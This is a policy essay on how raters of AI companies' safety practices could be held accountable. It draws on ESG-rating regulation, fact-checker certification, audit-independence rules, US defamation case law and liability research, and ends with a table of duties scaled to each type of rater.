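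Another problem with regrading old evidence, besides the cost, is that reviewers know what happened later. Someone who has read about a scandal in May will struggle to judge a company's policy as it looked the previous November, and the restated score will tend to be too harsh. This is a good reason to restate only the previous edition. After a complete overhaul, a small team should declare a break in the series, leave out the trend arrows and start again, because losing one comparison is better for readers than getting a misleading one.

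### Checking a rater's trend

The quickest check is to pick a company whose grade has changed and look for the reason. A rater that takes comparison seriously gives the old score, the new score and at least one score recalculated so that both periods use the same method. It also states plainly how much of the change comes from the new method. It should do this for companies that rose as well as those that fell. If the rater prints arrows showing a rise or fall but doesn't explain them, they deserve little weight, especially when the score has moved by only a few hundredths.

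Opening the previous edition also helps. Its web address should still work, its scores should match what newspapers reported at the time, and it should include the full method. A reader can then compare that method with the current one sentence by sentence. Every difference, including reviewers who left and rules that were dropped, should appear in the change log with a date and a reason.

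## Who should enforce these duties, and what enforcement costs

The Future of Life Institute's latest published method no longer includes the rule that at least three reviewers must grade each domain, and nobody outside FLI can make it explain why. Most AI safety raters are in this position. They can publish good policies and later abandon them, and the worst that happens is that a careful reader notices. Four arrangements could change that:

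| Arrangement | Who acts | Sanction | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published policy | the rater | embarrassment | the rater drops a rule and nobody notices |
| Checks by users | funders, journalists, buyers, other raters | they stop funding or using the rating | checking is expensive, so people leave it to someone else |
| Shared code with an outside assessor | the assessor and the body that runs the code | loss of certification | nobody cares about the certificate |
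| Law with a supervisor | a regulator and the courts | fines, orders and bans | small raters close, or officials use their powers against critics |

### Promises, and users who check them

A published policy binds a rater only if outsiders can tell when the rater has broken it. Nobody can prove that a rater has broken a promise to "take accuracy seriously", but if it promises to decide every correction request within ten working days, a company that has waited three weeks can publicly point out the missed deadline. The rater could also report each year how many correction requests it received, how many reviewers recused themselves from rating a company, and which of its own deadlines it missed.

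In its seventh recommendation, IOSCO suggests that users of ESG ratings do some checking themselves. They could look at how recent the information is, how the rater fills gaps in it, how much of the rating depends on judgement, whether the rated company took part, and what the rating is suitable for.

Financial firms spend heavily on checking the ratings they buy. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 111 users of ESG ratings in late 2024. Its consultation paper, *ESG (Environmental, Social, Governance) ratings* (2025), estimates that about 3,400 firms, or 63% of users, check these ratings, spending about £146,000 each per year. That totals £495 million, compared with the £622 million that all users spent on data products that include ESG ratings. Even so, 33% of users found it hard to understand what a rating was supposed to measure, and 38% had trouble getting access to the method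 or the data.

Funders are in a much better position to enforce the four duties than readers or journalists. No reader of a free AI safety grade will spend £146,000 on checking it, and a journalist on deadline may have twenty minutes. Funders are few, can ask for documents that readers never see, and can make the duties a condition of the next grant. Losing a grant would hurt a non-profit far more than a critical blog post would. But a funder may like the grades too much to look closely, or may own shares in one of the graded companies.

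Raters that reuse each other's evidence should check it too. FLI could pick ten of SaferAI's entries at random in each edition, compare them with the original documents and publish the number of mistakes.

### What voluntary codes have achieved

Several financial centres tried voluntary codes for ESG raters before, or instead of, passing a law. OECD's *The Role of Capital Market Service Providers in Corporate Governance*, a survey of 50 jurisdictions, describes how each one checks compliance:

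| Place | Who checks | What a rater risks by ignoring the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | nobody; a trade body lists the raters that sign up but doesn't confirm that they comply | nothing |
| Japan | the financial regulator, through surveys | no penalty, though the regulator could step in later |
| Singapore | nobody, unless the rater hires an auditor; the public list marks those that do | a less impressive entry on the list |
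| Hong Kong | nobody; raters publish a statement explaining any departures | questions from fund managers, whom the regulator encourages to refer to the code |
| Korea | a council set up by the three domestic raters; the regulator also reports every year on who complies | a public finding against it |

The UK has the clearest record, and it isn't encouraging. The International Capital Market Association, the trade body in the table, published its code in December 2023. About a year later, 48% of the users in the FCA's survey had concerns about transparency, 55% about raters' systems and controls, and 26% about conflicts of interest. The FCA did not compare raters that had signed the code with raters that hadn't, so the code may have helped a little. But the FCA's cost-benefit analysis assumed that raters' practices would not improve without regulation. In an earlier government consultation,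 95% of respondents supported regulating raters.

Korea is probably the best comparison for AI safety because both have only a handful of raters. Three raters policing one another could easily agree to be lenient. The regulator's yearly report makes that harder, because the regulator issues no ratings itself and must also put its judgement in writing.

Fact-checkers have gone further than most ESG raters. Since 2016, the International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute, has had a code that commits signatories to non-partisanship, openness about their sources, funding and methods, and honest corrections. This covers much of what an AI safety rater should do. An outside assessor, usually a journalist or academic who knows the country, compares the organisation's published work with the code and writes a report. The network's board then decides whether to certify the organisation.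 Certification expires, so the organisation must repeat the process to renew it.

The certificate mattered mainly because Meta required it. Meta paid certified fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms, so an organisation that lost its certificate could lose that income. In August 2023 Meta suspended RMIT FactLab, an Australian fact-checker whose certificate had lapsed during renewal. The suspension came during a referendum campaign and followed complaints from Sky News Australia, whose coverage FactLab had criticised. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, and the certificate immediately lost much of its value there.

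A code for AI safety raters needs someone outside the field to care about the certificate. That shouldn't be a company the raters grade, so funders and newsrooms would be safer choices than developers.

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. AEF-1 covers tests of models that developers open up to evaluators, so it offers little guidance on grading a company from public documents. Raters could still adopt its terms on independence and add their own on fact-checking and changes of method.

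A code for AI safety raters would be cheap to enforce. If an assessor needed three days per rater and charged €800 a day, assessing four raters would cost €9,600 a year. Finding independent assessors would be harder, because anyone who knows the field well probably knows the raters. But assessors wouldn't need an opinion about AI risk, so a retired auditor or a statistician from another field could check whether a score follows from the published method, whether the errata log is complete and whether every reviewer filed a declaration.

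### What a regulator can do to a rater

A regulator can compel a rater that would never sign a code. If a rater breaks the European Union's ESG Ratings Regulation, Article 35 requires ESMA to do at least one of the following:

- suspend or withdraw its authorisation or recognition
- ban it from publishing or distributing ratings until it has fixed the problem
- order it to stop the infringement
- fine it
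- issue a public notice.

Most of these measures also apply to a rater that operates without permission or claims an exemption whose conditions it doesn't meet. A non-profit that sold its data while claiming to be exempt could therefore face a ban or a fine.

Article 36 limits fines to 10% of a rater's annual net turnover, but a rater that profited from the infringement must pay at least as much as it gained. Under Article 37, ESMA can also charge a rater 3% of its average daily turnover for each day that it ignores an order, for up to six months.

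These limits work for a company that lives on subscriptions, but they do little to a charity. EU accounting law defines net turnover as income from selling goods and services, which would normally leave out grants. Take a non-profit with €900,000 in grants and €100,000 from selling data:

maximum fine = 10% × €100,000 = €10,000

daily penalty = 3% × (€100,000 ÷ 365) = about €8

Six months of daily penalties would total roughly €1,500. Such a rater would fear only the ban on publishing, which is also the measure a government unhappy with a bad grade would most like to use.

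The Regulation contains safeguards against that. ESMA has to appoint an investigator who had no part in supervising the ratings in question and who may not take part in the decision. The rater can respond to the findings before ESMA acts, except in an emergency, and the Court of Justice can cancel a fine or change its amount. ESMA also has to publish its measures within ten working days. Any country that wants to supervise AI safety raters should copy all these safeguards, along with the rule against interfering with the content of grades.

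The UK is taking longer. The Treasury consulted on regulating ESG raters in 2023, and the FCA published its final rules on 3 November 2026, according to Professional Adviser. Applications open on 24 June 2027, a year before raters need authorisation, according to the FCA's web page for the rules, *PS26/22*. The first binding duty will therefore come about five years after the first consultation. FLI changes its method with every edition, so a detailed statute for AI safety ratings would probably describe methods no longer in use by the time it took effect.

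UK law covers ratings that are likely to influence an investment, whether or not the company asked for them, but it exempts most raters that don't charge. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it excludes ratings produced in charitable, academic or journalistic work if the raters either receive no payment or other financial advantage or produce ratings only occasionally. *UK moves to regulate ESG ratings*, by the law firm CMS, describes an exemption for overseas raters that supply UK users without remuneration. FLI and SaferAI would probably be exempt for these reasons.

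The FCA estimated that its proposals would cost £92 million over ten years, in present value. That averages about £1.15 million for each of the roughly 80 ESG raters in the UK market, although large raters would presumably pay more than small ones. *FCA introduces new regime for ESG rating providers* (Brearley, 2026) reports that the FCA intends the requirements to be proportionate to a firm's size. Raters will also pay fees, and the FCA outlined its plans for these in November, according to BusinessGreen's *FCA sets out regulatory fees for ESG ratings providers* (2026).

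The FCA weighs that cost against estimated benefits of £670 million. This estimate depends on the new rules saving 75% of the £104 million a year that users spend resolving problems with ratings or asking for information that isn't readily available. A saving of about 10% would still cover the costs. But readers of AI safety ratings spend next to nothing on checking, so the benefit of similar rules for them would have to come from better decisions, which are much harder to value.

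### Auditors face stricter rules, for different reasons

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Other AI laws show what "independent" can mean. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. Its rules disqualify an auditor who helped to build, use or distribute the tool, or who, during the audit, has a job with the employer or the vendor or a significant financial interest in either. Article 31 of the EU's AI Act requires the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars them from consulting that could compromise their judgement.

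AI safety raters should borrow the rule on competitors, which the EU's rules for ESG analysts lack.

The rest of the rules for auditors fit AI safety raters less well. An auditor usually gets its fee from the company it audits and hopes to be hired again, so the law focuses on money from that company. An AI safety rater is more likely to have a donor who owns shares in a developer or a reviewer who campaigns against one, and the rules for auditors barely cover either conflict.

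Audit laws may also create a conflict of interest that AI safety raters don't have yet. From 2028 Illinois will require developers to have auditors, and organisations that already grade safety frameworks would be obvious candidates. A rater that audits a company for a fee should stop grading it, and should announce that policy before it is offered its first audit contract.

New York's experience also suggests that a legal duty alone isn't enough. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published bias audits for only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so many of the others may have had no duty to publish anything. Outsiders couldn't tell which employers had that duty, so the law was very hard to enforce.

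### In the US, a grade is usually an opinion

Raters in the United States have strong constitutional protection. In 1993 a Colorado school district sold bonds without hiring Moody's to rate them. During the sale, Moody's published a negative outlook on the district's finances. Buyers withdrew, and the district had to reprice the bonds, which it said cost about $770,000. In *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for Moody's because a statement as vague as "negative outlook" can't be proved false.

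A case about safety ratings had the same outcome. In *Aviation Charter v. Aviation Research Group/US* (2005), a charter airline sued over a poor rating, and another appeals court held that the rating was a subjective interpretation of the underlying data.

The protection has limits. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a false statement of fact can be defamatory even when it is presented as part of an opinion. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a court declined to protect credit ratings that agencies had given only to a select group of investors. An AI safety rater that sells grades privately might therefore have less protection than one that publishes them.

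Under these rulings, a vague grade is the hardest to attack in court, while a rater that publishes all its evidence gives a company's lawyers many factual statements to dispute. The rater is still better off publishing its evidence, because US law generally protects an opinion when the facts behind it are disclosed and true. The fact-check window helps the rater correct those facts, so it is also an inexpensive way to reduce legal risk.

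Forcing a US rater to disclose information would also be difficult. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state's attorney general, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. A law that made non-profit raters publish their donors would face the same objection. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked Texas from enforcing a disclosure law against the two largest proxy advisers, firms that recommend how shareholders should vote. The law would have made them attach a warning to advice that considered social or environmental goals.

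### When accountability becomes a weapon

NewsGuard, an American company, scores news websites from 0 to 100 on nine published criteria. It contacts a website before criticising it, names the people who wrote the rating and publishes corrections. It still ran into trouble, despite being unusually accountable for this field.

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded a large number of documents from NewsGuard while investigating advertising boycotts. The FTC later approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that restrict how the merged company may steer advertising away from publishers. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, alleging that the agency wrote the conditions to stop Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings, after lobbying by Newsmax, a broadcaster with a low score. The FTC describes its work as ordinary competition enforcement,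 which could properly address collusion among advertisers.

In a similar case, the FTC sent a demand to Media Matters, a non-profit that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation for the reporting.

Companies can do much the same through litigation. In 2025 OpenAI, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. They included FLI and Encode, whose founder Sneha Revanur sits on FLI's review panel. The requests covered funding and, in Encode's case, communications about California's SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Musk had once given FLI money, but requesting an organisation's messages about a bill goes well beyond that question. OpenAI also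 subpoenaed the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises, and the project's founder said insurers then refused to cover it.

These disputes should affect how raters carry out their duties. A rater that keeps every reviewer's grades on file, as the EU requires of ESG raters, creates records that a court could order it to hand over. It should still keep them, because nobody can investigate a complaint without them. But it should tell reviewers that it will keep their grades confidential unless a court orders otherwise, and it should get legal advice before it receives a subpoena. Publishing its list of funders in advance also gives a company one less reason to demand that list.

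FLI should also declare if OpenAI has subpoenaed a reviewer's organisation, so that readers know this before they look at the panel's grade for OpenAI. Without that disclosure, any company could complain of bias. But a subpoena alone should not require recusal, because a ruthless company could then try to disqualify critical reviewers by dragging them into its lawsuits.

### Liability can make ratings worse

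After the financial crisis, the US Congress tried to make credit raters more careful. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made them easier to sue and increased the penalties they could face. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the Act in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*.

The study found no sign that ratings had become more accurate. Raters gave lower ratings than before to otherwise similar companies. They also issued more false warnings, defined as speculative-grade ratings for companies that didn't default within a year. Investors reacted less to downgrades, presumably because downgrades had become less informative. The effects were stronger in industries where Moody's and S&P faced little competition from Fitch and had more reputation to protect. Raters were probably protecting themselves, since a rating that is too low is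 less likely to lead to a lawsuit than one that is too high.

This is a before-and-after comparison around a financial crisis, so some of the change could reflect lessons from the crash. But Dimitrov and colleagues control for the business cycle and for companies' characteristics, and a general loss of optimism wouldn't easily explain why downgrades became less informative. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) didn't adopt most of the Act's detailed rules for rating agencies until 2014, after the study period, so the threat of lawsuits and penalties is a more plausible cause than the new paperwork.

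Raters can also respond to liability by withdrawing. The Dodd-Frank Act made credit rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in prospectuses, and the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for new asset-backed securities stalled until SEC staff, within days of the Act becoming law, allowed issuers to leave the ratings out.

Liability would probably push AI safety grades up, although it pushed credit ratings down. Credit raters feared lawsuits from investors who had relied on a rating that was too high. An AI safety rater would mostly fear lawsuits from the companies it grades, and would be tempted to round up for those with the largest legal teams. A duty to publish the method carries much less of this risk, because the rater can comply fully and still give a failing grade.

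### The case for making raters answer to someone

The first argument for compulsion is that companies can't opt out of being rated. A developer can get an F, partly for ignoring a questionnaire, from an organisation that never saw its internal documents, and then see the grade reported in the press. If the method is poor but the stated facts are true, a US court probably won't help. Large developers can defend themselves in the media, but a start-up may lose a customer over a wrong grade and never learn why.

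The public reads these grades because it can't assess a frontier developer itself, so it can't assess the grades either. A careless rater can publish faster and more cheaply than a careful one, and may get more attention with harsher grades. Nothing currently rewards the careful rater for its extra work. Raters are also somewhat inconsistent when they mark companies down for weak accountability because voluntary promises aren't enough, then ask the public to accept their own.

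That last point is a good argument for outside assessment but a weaker one for a regulator. A developer that breaks its promises might release a dangerous model, whereas a free rater that breaks its promises publishes a bad grade, which others can criticise the same day. AI safety also has very few raters to lose, and governments have their own interests in the grades.

The case for enforcing these duties is stronger when a rater takes money for its grades. Paying users have a contract and a reason to expect care, the rater has income to pay for compliance, and commercial pressure on grades is a documented problem in ESG ratings. IOSCO advises against attaching legal consequences to ESG ratings. A government that attaches them to an AI safety grade should give the rated company the same protection as with any other official decision against it, including reasons and an appeal.

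How closely an AI safety rater is checked should depend more on its influence than on its size. Of the 50 jurisdictions the OECD covers, only India takes size into account in its rules for ESG raters. It requires small start-ups to have two specialists instead of four, and only a fraction of the capital required of larger raters. It also requires ESG raters to undergo a yearly audit by a firm with no other ties to them. Lower capital requirements for small raters make sense, but a small AI safety rater that newspapers quote every week needs outside checks as much as a large one.

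In the table below, each type of rater also has the duties of the types above it.

| Type of rater | Duties | Who enforces them | Reason for the step up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual with a free website | publish the method and evidence; declare own interests and funding; correct errors with a date; keep old versions online | the rater's own policy and its readers | starting point: one person can do all of this in a few days a year |
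| Free non-profit | declarations and recusals for all reviewers; fact-check window and published replies; complaints to someone outside the rating team; change log with restated scores | an outside assessor under a shared code, with funders requiring certification | it has staff, donors and a panel, so more interests can affect a grade, and the press and policymakers repeat its results |
| Paid rater | registration; no consulting or audits for companies it grades; formal complaints procedure; records that allow a regulator to reconstruct each grade | a regulator that may not interfere with grades or methods | payment gives it a reason to please customers and the means to pay for supervision |
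| Rater whose grades have legal effect | independence from rated companies and their competitors; notice before any change of method; written reasons for each grade; a right of appeal | the authority that relies on the grade, with review by a court | a company can lose a contract or a market because of the grade, and can't answer it with criticism alone |
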